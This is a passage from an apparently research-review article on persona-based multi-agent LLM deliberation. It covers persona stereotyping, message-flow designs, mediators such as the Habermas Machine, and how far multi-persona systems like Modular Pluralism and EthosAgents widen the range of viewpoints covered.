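| OLMo 2 1B | 73% | 76% | 43% | 40% |

A separate set of human reviews covered 97.6% of the perspectives. Together, Gemini's personas raised almost every topic that people do, but they combined the topics so similarly that their reviews fell, on average, into fewer than two of the five groups. A coverage score that only counts mentions would not measure this similarity.

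Star ratings show a similar pattern. On a subset of ten books, people gave an average of 3.5 stars, and GPT-4.1 mini gave 4.1 with the plain prompt. Personas brought its average down to 3.5, but the standard deviation of its ratings was 0.7, against 1.3 for people, so it gave far fewer very high or very low ratings.

The researchers chose the number of perspectives, and other groupings might give different percentages. Each perspective is a mix of topics, so two reviews with opposite verdicts could count as the same perspective. The percentages are therefore better evidence that the personas discuss similar topics than that a political or moral position is missing.

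### Real discussions on Wikipedia

A deliberating agent also has to respond to other people. *Wiki-Talkie* (Fucci, Bacciu and colleagues, 2026) used Wikipedia editors' discussions of changes to articles, in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. An agent read the real comments so far, then wrote the next comment in the role of the editor who wrote the real one.

The researchers compared five kinds of instruction. In the simplest, they told the agent only that it was a Wikipedia editor. Another added a profile based on the editor's public user page, with details such as profession and interests. A third listed behavioural traits that a model had inferred from the editor's comments, and a fourth added the model's reasons for inferring them. The last included 5 to 20 of the editor's past comments.

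Past comments worked best in all five languages. Fucci and colleagues labelled what each comment did, such as asking, criticising or promising an edit, and used Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the mix of labels differed between agents and editors. For the model closest to the editors, the user-page profile barely changed the divergence, from 0.150 to 0.147 on average. With past comments, its divergence was 0.085 in English. The profile did not help the other three models on this measure. Profiles also generally made the wording less like the editor's own, probably because agents worked irrelevant personal details into their replies.

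Past comments contain more text than profiles, but length alone is unlikely to explain their advantage, because Fucci and colleagues found that longer profiles did not consistently help. However, they did not compare past comments with summaries of equal length.

The agents were too agreeable under every instruction. They made more requests, promised more edits and expressed less disapproval than the editors did. Their share of negative acts was 2 to 10 percentage points lower than the editors', depending on the model and the instruction. This matters more for a deliberation system than wording does, because an agent that rarely objects cannot expose what another agent has left out. However, the test measures how editors talk, not whether an agent defends the position its editor held.

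### Flattening and stereotyping

Wang and colleagues compared models' answers with those of 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. Some participants answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would, such as a sighted person imitating a blind person. The models' answers were often closer to the imitations than to what group members said themselves. On the question of what it is like to have a given identity in America, this was true in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for non-binary people. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border.

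Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training text. Writers seldom state their own identity, so text that names a group often comes from outsiders. Replacing the label "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought the answers closer to what Black participants wrote, though a gap remained.

They also found flattening, meaning that the models' answers for a group varied less than those of people in that group. Across a hundred answers for each group and question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five points on an opinion scale. Training rewards a model for predicting likely text, which favours a group's most common answer over less common ones. Raising the randomness setting didn't solve this, because GPT-4 became incoherent before its answers were as varied in meaning as people's.

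These were 2023 models, but related problems appear in newer tests. Chen and colleagues gave survey profiles to Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models, and asked each to predict the respondent's answers. They compared the models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with similar demographics. On US social attitudes, the table was right 59% of the time, and the best model tied with it. On values questions from 63 countries, the table was right about 39% of the time, while the models were right between 17% and 28% of the time.

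The models also exaggerated how much group membership matters. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the variation in answers lies between groups rather than within them. Political views account for about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real people, but as much as 67% in the simulated answers. Larger models did no better on this measure.

The totals can be accurate despite a distortion of this size, as in Wu and Bodhwani's example of swapped preferences. Suppose two equally large political camps support the car-free centre at 65% and 55%. Camp membership explains about 1% of the variation in support. If the simulated camps support it at 100% and 20%, overall support is still 60%, but membership now explains 67% of the variation. A persona from the second camp will usually oppose the car-free centre, although most real members of that camp support it.

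Flattening and exaggeration can occur together, since a group whose members all sound alike is easier to tell apart from another group. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) found that simulated members of a group varied less than real members, while the models' stereotypes of the groups were unrealistically far apart. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) found that demographic profiles improved predictions of group averages for five of seven models, but did so by pulling individuals towards the centre of their group. Dialogue history partly counteracted this, which is consistent with the Wikipedia result, but GPT-5 simulated the users and may have added its own stereotypes.

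By contrast, *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) examined pairs of groups whose real members gave very different answers and found that the simulated answers were often similar. The study defined groups by up to four attributes at once. Some of the human differences may be due to chance in small groups, and a model would have no reason to reproduce those. The choice of questions may also matter, because Chen and colleagues found the strongest exaggeration in attitudes linked to politics or identity.

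### How much a profile can explain

Even a perfect simulator can only use the information in its instructions. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) examined ten datasets in which people rated texts, for instance for toxicity or politeness. The available facts about the raters explained about 10% or less of the variation in their ratings. By contrast, the facts recorded in the American National Election Studies, which included political attitudes and behaviour as well as demographics, explained 72% of the variation in the 2012 presidential vote.

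Persona prompts helped in proportion to how much of the variation in people's answers the profile explained, and had little effect when it explained little. On survey questions, a 70-billion-parameter model captured up to 81% of the variation that a statistical model fitted to people's answers could explain. For the car-free centre, telling an agent how someone travels to work probably makes more sense than specifying their age and sex. If age and sex don't predict residents' views, an agent that changes its position because of them is stereotyping.

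### Difference or resemblance?

A designer who only wants agents to differ needs little human data. Wang and colleagues tested personas as a source of variety on tasks such as imagining the harms of a new app. Short random biographies gave the widest range of answers on three of the four models, and the widest range never required demographic labels. The pool in *Prompts to Proxies* also produced more varied answers than the two pools it was compared with, because its software searched for variety in the answers themselves.

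How agents resemble people depends on the human data used. Weighting agents to fit a survey brings their combined answers close to a population's proportions, and using people's past comments brings an agent's behavior closer to how people argue. Neither method makes each agent represent its assigned viewpoint faithfully. Demographic labels are the weakest basis for doing that, because they invite stereotypes and leave the model to guess the opinions.

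When an answer should include every reasonable view, value profiles written from clusters are the most promising of the four methods. Each profile is based on positions that real people took on the question, and even a small group can have its own. The profiles exaggerate the differences between groups, so a designer should ask members of each group whether their profile represents them before the agents start deliberating. Training a separate model on each community's writing and letting real people instruct their own agents are more direct ways to make agents resemble the people they represent.

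## How do agents and a mediator arrive at one answer?

After choosing the personas, a designer must decide whose messages each agent reads, in what order the agents write, how they should treat one another's views, when the exchange stops, and how the mediator combines the results. Any of these choices can cause the loss of a viewpoint that an agent represented faithfully at the start.

### Who reads whom

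*The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) describes the flow of messages as a directed graph in which each agent is a point and an arrow from A to B means B receives A's response in every round. If every agent receives every other agent's response, n agents need n(n − 1) arrows, or 20 for five agents and 380 for twenty. Most systems use fewer. The Plurals software by Ashkinaze and colleagues offers four structures.

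| Structure | Who reads whom | Possible use for the car-free centre |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Nobody reads anyone else | Twenty simulated residents each list their concerns |
| Chain | Each agent reads earlier answers | A draft plan passes from one resident to the next |
| Debate | Two agents read each other, for a set number of cycles | A supporter and an opponent exchange arguments |
| Graph | The designer draws the arrows | A disabled driver's comments reach everyone else before they write |

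In an ensemble, agents answer in parallel, so none can influence another. In a chain, the designer can limit how many earlier answers each agent sees, repeat the sequence, or shuffle the order each time. In a graph, an agent with more outgoing arrows has more influence. In an example from Ashkinaze and colleagues, agents comment on a company memo about a workplace incident, and a woman's comments go to a human resources manager, a public relations officer and a new employee before they write their own. Arrows in a Plurals graph cannot form a loop, so the woman cannot correct how the others interpret her comments.

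The first agent's answer can influence the ones that follow. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) noticed that in debates between three agents on the small model Llama 3 8B, later speakers often polished the first agent's answer instead of offering their own ideas. Making every agent write a draft before reading the others reduced the average cosine similarity of their final answers from 0.888 to 0.870. Similarity fell further, to 0.845, when agents saw only the solutions from the previous round and could not discuss them. Accuracy on a reasoning test rose in both cases. These differences are modest and come from questions with known answers, but an independent first draft is easy to add and at least records each agent's view.

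### Instructions and stopping rules

Plurals gives each agent "combination instructions" on what to do with other agents' answers. One template asks agents to criticise and revise a text, and another adapts the instructions that New York gives to jurors. To test whether such instructions work, Ashkinaze and colleagues generated pairs of debates on 30 US ballot measures. The instructions differed in one line, which told agents either to favour rational arguments or to value emotional forms such as storytelling. Twenty people correctly identified which text came from which instruction 89% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

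Most of the software's templates tell agents to build on one another's answers instead of arguing. This may worsen a problem seen in the simulated Wikipedia editors, which objected less than real ones. Ashkinaze and colleagues noticed during development that models kept to their personas better when told not to be "overly polite", but they did not formally test this.

The exchange can stop after a fixed number of rounds or once enough agents agree. Kaesberg and colleagues compared rules that required more than half, more than two-thirds or all of the agents to agree. Debates under these rules ended after 1.4 rounds on average. On one test of general knowledge, even unanimity took one or two rounds. Agents that agree this quickly have little time to discover what an answer leaves out. Adding rounds may not help, though, because accuracy on the reasoning test tended to fall slightly when the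 researchers made agents talk for longer before voting.

### What the Plurals audience experiments measured

Ashkinaze and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether a simulated focus group could write text that appeals to a real audience. In one, GPT-4o wrote descriptions of a solar panel company meant to appeal to conservatives. The single-model version came from one prompt. For the Plurals version, ten simulated conservatives, based on respondents to the American National Election Studies, each described the features they would want, and a moderator turned their comments into a 50-word pitch. Twenty real conservatives compared 15 pairs of pitches and chose the Plurals version 88% of the time.

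The other two experiments used Claude Sonnet and a graph. The model drafted an idea for a charter school or a homeless shelter, three simulated liberals criticised it, and another agent revised it. Liberal parents preferred the revised school proposal to a single model's in 69% of trials, and liberals preferred the revised shelter proposal in 66%. The single model reasoned step by step before answering, which made it a stronger baseline than in the solar panel experiment. Neither experiment included a draft that the model revised without personas, so some of the advantage may come from the extra editing.

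In the solar panel pilots, when the model was asked directly to appeal to conservatives, it used political appeals, such as mentioning that a veteran had founded the company. The simulated conservative personas asked for few political features, and Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that they raised practical concerns, such as rural weather, that real conservatives share.

These experiments measured how much a text appealed to an audience, not which viewpoints it covered. In each one, members of one political camp said which of two texts they found more compelling, and nobody listed the viewpoints on solar power or checked which ones the texts contained. A text can appeal to its audience and still omit viewpoints. For example, a pitch for the car-free centre might win over every shop owner by promising more customers, yet leave out disabled drivers. The experiments are better evidence for steerable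 pluralism, since they show that simulated members of a group can help a model write for that group.

### A constructed example

In this invented example, a city asks three agents on the same base model whether to close its centre to cars. Each agent writes a statement without seeing the others. Each then reads the other two statements and writes one reply.

| Persona | First statement | Reply |
|---|---|---|
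| Resident with asthma | Wants the closure because exhaust fumes keep her indoors | Still wants the closure, but would allow morning deliveries |
| Shop owner | Opposes the closure because suppliers must reach his door | Would accept it if deliveries can continue until 10 a.m. |
| Driver who uses a wheelchair | Wants permits for disabled drivers, because the bus stop is too far from the clinic, and fears that permits will be hard to get | Welcomes the compromise on deliveries and hopes the plan will consider accessibility |

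The mediator reads the replies and reports broad support for a car-free centre with morning deliveries and attention to accessibility.

The driver's view is lost in two steps. First, her demand for permits becomes a general hope in her reply, perhaps because the other statements are about fumes and deliveries and the model tends to produce agreeable replies. The mediator then summarises only the replies, which don't mention the clinic, the bus stop or the permits. The answer might still score on a value checklist because it mentions accessibility.

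A mediator that also read the first statements could restore the point about permits, but it could not include the commuting nurse's view because no agent represented the nurse.

### Summaries, votes and rankings

Moderators in Plurals and the final stage of *Modular Pluralism* both summarise. A summary can include any number of views and explain the reasons for them, but nothing forces the summariser to include a particular view, and readers cannot tell from a fluent summary what is missing.

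Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes stricter requirements for summaries of discussions between people. Each summary would have to represent the main groups of opinion, include at least one minority criticism, and contain a "tension" line that names any unresolved conflict of values. An erasure score would penalise omissions:

erasure = Σ sal(x) × (1 − max sim(c, x)).

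Here x is a criticism flagged as important, sal(x) is its weight, and max sim(c, x) is its similarity to the closest clause c in the summary. If the driver's point about permits has a weight of 1 and its similarity to the phrase about accessibility is 0.6, the omission adds 0.4 to the score. Zaghouani also suggests testing whether a contribution had any influence by deleting it, generating the summary again and seeing which clauses change. The proposal is a design without experimental results, and an unfair mention of a criticism could still raise its similarity score, just as it could satisfy a value checklist.

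A vote or ranking follows an explicit rule, so anyone can check how the mediator reached its result. Suppose the three agents rank these statements:

- A: close the centre, with morning deliveries.
- B: close the centre, with morning deliveries and permits for disabled drivers.
- C: keep the centre open.

The resident and the shop owner both rank the statements A, B, C, because the resident wants as few cars as possible and the shop owner fears that permit holders will park in the delivery bays. The driver ranks them B, C, A. Statement A wins because it beats each of the others by two votes to one, even though the driver likes it least. A rule that protected the least satisfied participant would choose B, which nobody ranks below second. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes the choice of rule as a "transparent lever" for controlling how much weight different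 perspectives get.

Rules designed for people can also fail with agents. Kaesberg and colleagues tried approval voting, which lets agents vote for as many answers as they like. The agents often approved every answer, and 59% of debates ended without a decision.

Voting and ranking can only choose among existing options. A third kind of mediator instead searches for a new statement that most participants will accept. *Habermolt* (2026) has people's AI representatives write and rank the candidate statements, but the most thoroughly tested system of this kind works directly with people.

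### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a mediator built at Google DeepMind and named the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whose theory of deliberation inspired it. The experiments tested the mediator with 5,734 adults living in the United Kingdom rather than with personas, so the results don't show whether simulated participants would behave the same way.

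Groups usually had five members, who never spoke to one another. Given a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, each person privately wrote an opinion, averaging 65 words. The machine then produced a group statement in three steps:

1. A language model wrote many candidate statements from the opinions. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* gives 32 as an example.
2. A reward model predicted how each participant would rank the candidates.
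3. A voting rule called the Schulze method combined the predicted rankings and chose a winner.

The reward model uses the same kind of formula described earlier for training chatbots, but it also takes the participant's written opinion as input, so it can predict a different ranking for each person instead of learning one average preference. The Schulze method compares candidate statements two at a time, and a statement that beats all the others wins. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method compares the strength of the chains of victories that connect them. Near copies of a statement do not split its vote, which is useful when a model writes many similar candidates.

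Participants then ranked several of the machine's statements themselves, and the same voting rule picked the group's winner. Each person privately criticised the winning statement. The machine used the criticisms, the original opinions and the first winner to write revised statements, which participants ranked again. Finally, they chose between the first winner and the revised winner. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

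To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to write group statements. These mediators received instructions and were promised a bonus, but they were not professionals. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer on average (126 words against 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

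A separate panel of 155 people judged the machine's statements to be clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's perspective. The panel found no significant difference in whether the two kinds of statement included the minority's view or summarised the opinions fairly. The machine was therefore better at writing statements that people accepted, but there was no sign that it covered more of their views.

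Criticism improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 participants, people preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have favoured it because they had put more work into it, so in another experiment everyone wrote criticisms, but only one version of the machine received them. Participants still ranked that version's statements higher.

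Tessler and colleagues also estimated how much weight the statements gave to minorities. They turned each text into a vector and measured its position on a line from disagreement to agreement. If the majority's opinions average 1 on this line and the minority's average 0, a statement at 0.71 gives the minority a weight of 0.29. The first statements gave minorities an average weight of 0.29, which matched their average share of the group, 29%. The average rose to 0.36 in the revised statements, which suggests that the minority's criticisms had an effect. But this method only measures which side a text leans towards, so a vague statement halfway between two camps could score well while leaving out the arguments of both.

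Participants' own opinions converged too. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split 80–20 scores 60 points. Agreement rose by six to nine points, and in one set of groups, the share that were unanimous grew from 23% to 39%. Agreement did not rise among 372 people who rated one another's opinions without a mediator. In rounds that began with a disagreement, the majority grew more often (29–32% of the time) than the minority (20–26%).

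The results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Over three weekly sessions, the share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change.

### Agreement without argument

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the participants never deliberated. They wrote opinions and ranked statements alone, and could not defend a position or question someone else's. The machine treated their preferences as something to satisfy, whereas deliberation is supposed to let people work out what their preferences should be. Palomo Hernández adds that the procedure cannot end in a finding that the positions are irreconcilable, and that Habermas himself treats openness to agreement as a condition of discussion, not its required result. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*,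 also questions the nature of machine-generated agreement.

In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra notes that the experiments did not measure, for example, whether participants came to respect or trust people they had disagreed with. Without that respect or trust, a popular statement might be only a compromise in wording that leaves the underlying tensions unresolved.

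Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe several opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a "settled disagreement". In surveys after the sessions, participants often reported learning about other viewpoints. Privacy also helps, because nobody has to voice an unpopular opinion in front of the group. But the experiments had no condition in which participants argued directly with one another, so they cannot show whether reading a mediator's statement is a good substitute for a conversation.

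The main difficulty for coverage is that endorsing a statement differs from feeling represented by it. Someone can agree with a mild statement that leaves out her reasons, and can recognise her own view in a balanced answer that she would never endorse as a whole. An explainer titled *Habermas Machine* describes a session on compulsory voting in which the winning statement proposed that the government should encourage turnout without coercion, which no participant had suggested. This may have been a good compromise, but adding a new position does not improve coverage of the participants' existing ones. The problem could grow with group size, since *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that seeking endorsement from very large groups might produce short, bland statements.

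Replacing the people with agents adds risks. The revised statements gave minorities more weight after people had criticised the first version, and agents that rarely object may not supply such criticism. The simulated ballots may also be inaccurate. In the original study, Gemini 1.5 Pro predicted participants' rankings less accurately than the much smaller reward model trained for the task. Newer models may do better, but a designer should check their predictions against real rankings before using them as ballots.

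### Reporting disagreement as a result

A mediator can highlight disagreement instead of seeking agreement. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that a different prompt could make the Habermas Machine do this. Other systems are designed for it. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026), for example, describes a policy simulation that runs each value perspective on a different model. *EJAI* (2026) addresses environmental disputes over data centres. It gives two personas the same evidence, has the second reply to the first, and shows where they differ in a matrix.

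KITA AI, the policy debate system by Mayoral-Macau and colleagues, represents a debate as a graph of arguments. A language model or the user first chooses the personas and a value system for each. The agents then state their proposals as claims with supporting evidence and reasoning, and the software records which arguments attack which. To choose among them, the software uses a theory by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung and accepts an argument if every argument that attacks it has been defeated.

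Suppose an agent proposes closing the centre to cars. A second agent objects that disabled drivers could not reach the clinic, and a third answers that they could have permits. If the debate ends there, the answer defeats the objection and the proposal stands. If someone adds that permits take six weeks to arrive and nobody responds, the delay defeats the answer, so the objection holds again and the proposal falls. The user can trace the result to a particular argument, which is impossible with an ordinary summary. However, the method depends heavily on every agent replying when it should, because an unanswered objection counts as conceded. An agent that misses an objection can lose a position that real people would have defended.

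After the debate, several report writers read the same transcript, each through a different set of values, such as the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals. A policymaker can see how a proposal fares under each set. The designers can also run the system on a past policy debate, blocking web pages published after the decision, to see whether it reproduces the outcome. A model may reproduce the outcome from its training data, so they also alter the starting conditions and check that the proposals change accordingly. Their paper gives no results from these tests and no measure of coverage.

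In *Value-Preserving Architectures for Agentic AI Systems*, Pesare, Hose and colleagues (2026) propose removing the central coordinator because it could favour one perspective. Each agent holds a different position and exchanges messages directly with all the others. A consensus metric measures how far apart they are and determines when they stop. If the agents cannot reach a well-founded compromise, the user receives each agent's position and an account of the remaining disagreement.

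This design keeps some central control. When the metric shows that the agents are stuck, the system nudges them towards compromise, which could reduce the disagreement that the user needs to see. Whoever sets the metric also decides how much disagreement is worth reporting. The proposal includes illustrative scenarios but no experiment, so the size of this risk is unknown.

A list of disagreements is more useful if it explains why the agents disagree. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, sort cases by whether agents give similar reasons and whether they reach the same conclusion. Two agents might agree that closing the centre would clean the air and reduce shops' trade, yet reach opposite conclusions because they value these effects differently. More evidence is unlikely to settle that dispute, but it might help if the agents describe the situation differently.

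Wawer and Chudziak tested the idea on 600 social media comments that people had rated for hate speech. Five agents decided whether to keep or remove each comment. They all ran on one base model, with prompts that stressed concerns such as harm prevention or free expression. The table shows how much human annotators disagreed about the comments in each category, on a scale from 0 to 1, and what the system would do by default.

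| Agents' reasons | Agents' decisions | Comments | Human disagreement | Default action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Agree | 118 | 0.35 | Accept the decision and keep the different explanations |
| Similar | Agree | 24 | 0.64 | Accept the decision automatically |
| Different | Disagree | 382 | 0.75 | Seek more context |
| Similar | Disagree | 76 | 0.78 | Send the case to a person |

People disagreed more about the comments that divided the agents, so disagreement between agents is some evidence of disagreement between people. The evidence for separating conflicts over values from differences of interpretation is much weaker, because the last two rows are nearly the same (0.78 and 0.75). Flagging comments by category caught 85% of those that divided people most, but 60% of the flagged comments were false alarms, compared with 67% for random flagging.

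A system that reports disagreement only when its agents disagree could miss the division over the 24 comments in the second row. All or most of the agents reached the same decision on these comments for similar reasons, and the default rule would accept it without review, yet people were sharply divided.

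## Do several personas cover more viewpoints than one model?

A deliberation system can lose a viewpoint at several stages, so the basic test is whether its final answer covers more viewpoints than a single model's answer. In the main systems researchers have tested this way, the agents do not talk to each other. Each agent comments on the question alone, as in an ensemble built with Plurals, and a main model combines the comments. The results therefore apply to combining comments from several agents with personas, but not to discussion between agents.

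Newer multi-persona systems usually cover more viewpoints than a single model given only the question. Adding a short request for diverse views to the single model's prompt closes much of that gap, and sometimes all of it.

### Specialised models and a summariser

*Modular Pluralism* gets its variety by training agents on different text instead of giving them persona descriptions. Its six agents, called community models, are copies of Mistral 7B, a small open model, each trained further on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning writing from either news outlets or social media. A separate main model, which can be a commercial chatbot, reads their comments and answers the user.

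The main model uses the comments differently for each kind of pluralism. Let q be the question and m(1) to m(6) the six comments. For Overton pluralism, the main model reads all of them and writes a summary:

answer = LLM(q | m(1), …, m(6)).

For steerable pluralism, it first selects the comment that best reflects a requested attribute a, such as a political party, and then answers with only that comment in view:

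m = select(m(1), …, m(6) | q, a), then answer = LLM(q | m, a).

For distributional pluralism, the main model answers a multiple-choice question six times, reading a different comment each time. Each reading produces a set of probabilities d(i) over the options, and the system takes a weighted average:

d = Σ w(i) × d(i).

The weights add up to 1 and reflect the size of each community, such as the share of voters registered with each party.

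Suppose three community models comment on the car-free centre. After reading the supporters' comment, the main model puts 90% on closure, 5% on keeping the centre open and 5% on exemptions. After the opponents' comment, the figures are 10%, 85% and 5%, and after the disabled drivers' comment they are 20%, 10% and 70%. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the average is 59%, 29.5% and 11.5%, close to the city's actual split of 60–30–10. None of the three sets of figures is close to that split on its own. But the designer had to know the size of each group to set the weights, so the method mostly reproduces proportions the designer already knew.

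In the 2024 tests, the Overton mode raised coverage, measured with the checklist of values, by an average of 68.5% across six main models. The results varied widely. Coverage rose from 17% to 29% with Llama 2 13B as the main model, but fell from 17% to 15% with the smaller Llama 2 7B.

*Modular Pluralism* also tested a stronger baseline, a single model instructed to reflect "diverse values and perspectives". For Llama 3 8B, the instruction raised coverage from 21% to 31%, more than half of the improvement achieved with the six community models, which reached 39%. For Gemma 7B, it added only about one percentage point, while the community models added 11. Human judges and GPT-4 both preferred the merged answers to the prompted model's, with a win-rate advantage of 16.5% from one kind of judge and 45.8% from the other.

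Coverage also depended on the choice of communities. The researchers trained another set of agents on descriptions of cultural norms from different continents. With ChatGPT as the main model, the political agents covered 29% of the listed values, the cultural agents 26%, and a mixture of the two 38%.

### A health benchmark with a different result

In *VITAL*, Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025) tested Modular Pluralism on health questions. Their benchmark, also named VITAL, contains 1,649 situations for measuring coverage, each with a list of about seven relevant values, rights and duties. For the situation "Abstain from vaccination", the list includes health, autonomy and a duty to protect others. They used the same scoring method as the 2024 tests.

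Two newer systems have been tested on the same benchmark. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) introduced EthosAgents, which generates six personas for each question. *VISPA* instead creates its comments by altering a model's internal activity. The table shows the percentage of listed items that each method's answers covered.

| Main model | Question only | Request for diverse views | Modular Pluralism | EthosAgents | VISPA |
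|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.8 | 22.9 | 15.4 | 23.1 | 35.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 19.4 | 33.0 | 14.8 | 22.3 | 35.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.9 | 27.4 | 24.5 | 25.4 | 30.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 38.6 | 40.6 | 22.2 | 30.2 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.4 | 34.4 | 22.3 | 44.3 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 31.3 | 29.4 | 25.1 | 42.7 | 37.9 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 26.7 | 32.2 | 18.1 | 21.1 | 34.9 |
| Average | 26.9 | 31.4 | 20.3 | 29.9 | 36.4 |

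Modular Pluralism scored below the plain model on six of the seven models, and below the model prompted for diverse views on all seven. EthosAgents beat the plain model on five, but the prompted model beat EthosAgents on four and had a higher average. Zhong and colleagues took their baseline scores from the VITAL paper but left out the prompted ones, which makes the personas look more useful than they do in the full comparison. VISPA beat both the plain and prompted baselines on every model, although its paper also omits the prompted scores.

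The paper gives two EthosAgents scores for Qwen2.5 14B, 42.7% in one table and 25.5% in another. The lower score would put EthosAgents below the plain model, but the paper's confidence interval, 41.2% to 42.7%, supports the higher one. All seven main models date from 2024 or earlier, and a current model may need less help to produce several views.

Human judgements changed along with the coverage scores. In the 2024 tests, judges who compared ChatGPT's answers preferred those produced with Modular Pluralism to those produced by asking for diverse views. When Shetty and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 100 health situations, also with ChatGPT, Modular Pluralism had no clear advantage over any baseline, and the prompted answers did best against it. One possible reason is that the community models learned little about kidney donation or vaccines from political news and social media.

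### Short answers and lost comments

Merging may also explain the poor result. Across the eight main models that Shetty and colleagues tested (the seven above and Llama 2 70B), Modular Pluralism's answers averaged 8.5 sentences, against 12.7 for the plain answers and 13.2 for the prompted ones. The checklist measure favours longer answers, so the multi-agent system probably scored lower here because its answers were shorter.

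Shorter answers could plausibly account for all of Modular Pluralism's lower coverage with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's plain answers averaged 9.2 sentences and covered 26.7% of the items, while Modular Pluralism's averaged 5.2 sentences and covered 18%. If every sentence had the same independent chance of matching an item, cutting the plain answers to 5.2 sentences would reduce their coverage to about 16%. This estimate is rough because real sentences aren't independent or equally informative.

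Answer length cannot explain every difference in coverage. Shetty and colleagues also tested a routing method, in which the main model picks the most suitable community model and reads only its comment, whereas Modular Pluralism summarises six comments. With Llama 2 7B, both methods produced answers averaging 7.1 sentences, but routing covered 19.6% of the items and Modular Pluralism 15.4%. Routing scored higher on these health questions with all eight main models, though sometimes only slightly.

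Together, the six comments covered 47.8% of the checklist, while the merged answers covered between 15% and 25%, depending on the main model. Some of this fall is again due to length, because six comments contain more sentences than one merged answer. Shetty and colleagues also attribute the fall to the main model's tendency to favour comments in certain positions in the list. This gap between a pool of answers and a single text is also why the pooled OvertonScore of 0.687 calls for caution.

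*Modular Pluralism* had already found signs of this loss. It counted a comment as reflected if the comment implied at least one sentence of the final answer, and only 51% of comments met that test. Comments from the social media models met it more often than those from the news models (58% against 45%), perhaps because they were more distinctive. About a third of the sentences in the final answers contained something that no community model had supplied. A merged answer therefore includes some material that the main model added, which users can't distinguish from the rest.

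Shetty and colleagues then replaced the six trained community models with six role-playing agents on ordinary Mistral 7B. GPT-4o chose the roles for each situation from a prepared pool. The role-playing agents' comments, before they were merged, covered 44.2% of the checklist, compared with 47.8% for the trained models. Ten role-playing agents covered 49.4%. On this measure, giving a model a suitable role description worked almost as well as extra training, and it takes far fewer resources.

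### How much does the first persona add?

EthosAgents develops this idea by writing new personas for every situation, in three steps:

1. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, writes six contrasting personas. Each has a name, a core value, an ethical framework, a right or duty, an emotion and a stakeholder role.
2. Qwen2.5 7B writes a comment of about 180 words from the perspective of each persona.
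3. The main model merges the six comments into one answer.

One persona, the "Public Health Steward", values collective wellbeing, reasons as a utilitarian, stresses the duty to reduce harm to the population, and speaks for public health systems. Such a persona resembles an ethical position more than a particular member of the public. It isn't based on human data, so it has the same weaknesses as other freely invented characters.

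Zhong and colleagues varied the number of personas, using Qwen2.5 7B as the main model. The table shows their results alongside the plain model's score.

| Personas | Coverage | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.4% | – |
| 1 | 38.0% | 47% |
| 2 | 40.4% | 67% |
| 3 | 43.7% | 95% |
| 6 | 44.3% | 100% |

Almost half of the gain came with the first persona. Multiple perspectives cannot explain that part, because there was only one to merge. The second and third personas together added 5.7 percentage points, which is better evidence that multiple perspectives help. The last three added only 0.6 points combined.

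Adding the first persona changes several things. The main model receives a 180-word draft to build on, which the plain model lacks. DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, has also already processed the situation to write the persona. The instructions for the comment call for two or three core moral values and for specific rights or duties, which are the categories on the VITAL checklist. The plain model gets no such instructions. Zhong and colleagues did not test a comment written to the same instructions without a persona, so their results cannot separate these explanations.

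Coverage depends heavily on what the persona descriptions contain. When Zhong and colleagues reduced them to a name, a core value and a right or duty, coverage with Qwen2.5 7B fell from 44.3% to 36.4%, below that of a single fully described persona. Restoring the ethical framework helped most, possibly because a framework such as utilitarianism changes the reasons in a comment, while an emotion may only change its tone.

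Using a stronger model to write the comments did not always increase coverage. Replacing Qwen2.5 7B with the much larger DeepSeek-V3 as the comment writer lowered coverage from 44.3% to 37.6% when Qwen2.5 7B merged the comments, but raised it from 22.3% to 26.4% when Llama 2 13B did. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a more capable model may produce more unified moral reasoning and so cover fewer values. This test changed the model that wrote the comments, so it does not show how much DeepSeek-R1 contributed by choosing the personas.

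Six personas can also repeat one another. In a situation about refusing to share junk food with a severely obese person, at least three of them argued from health despite having different names and frameworks, and the third such argument added little. Another persona spoke as a "Food Owner", an abstract role that doesn't represent any real group with a stake in the matter. The final answer covered only 21% of the listed items.

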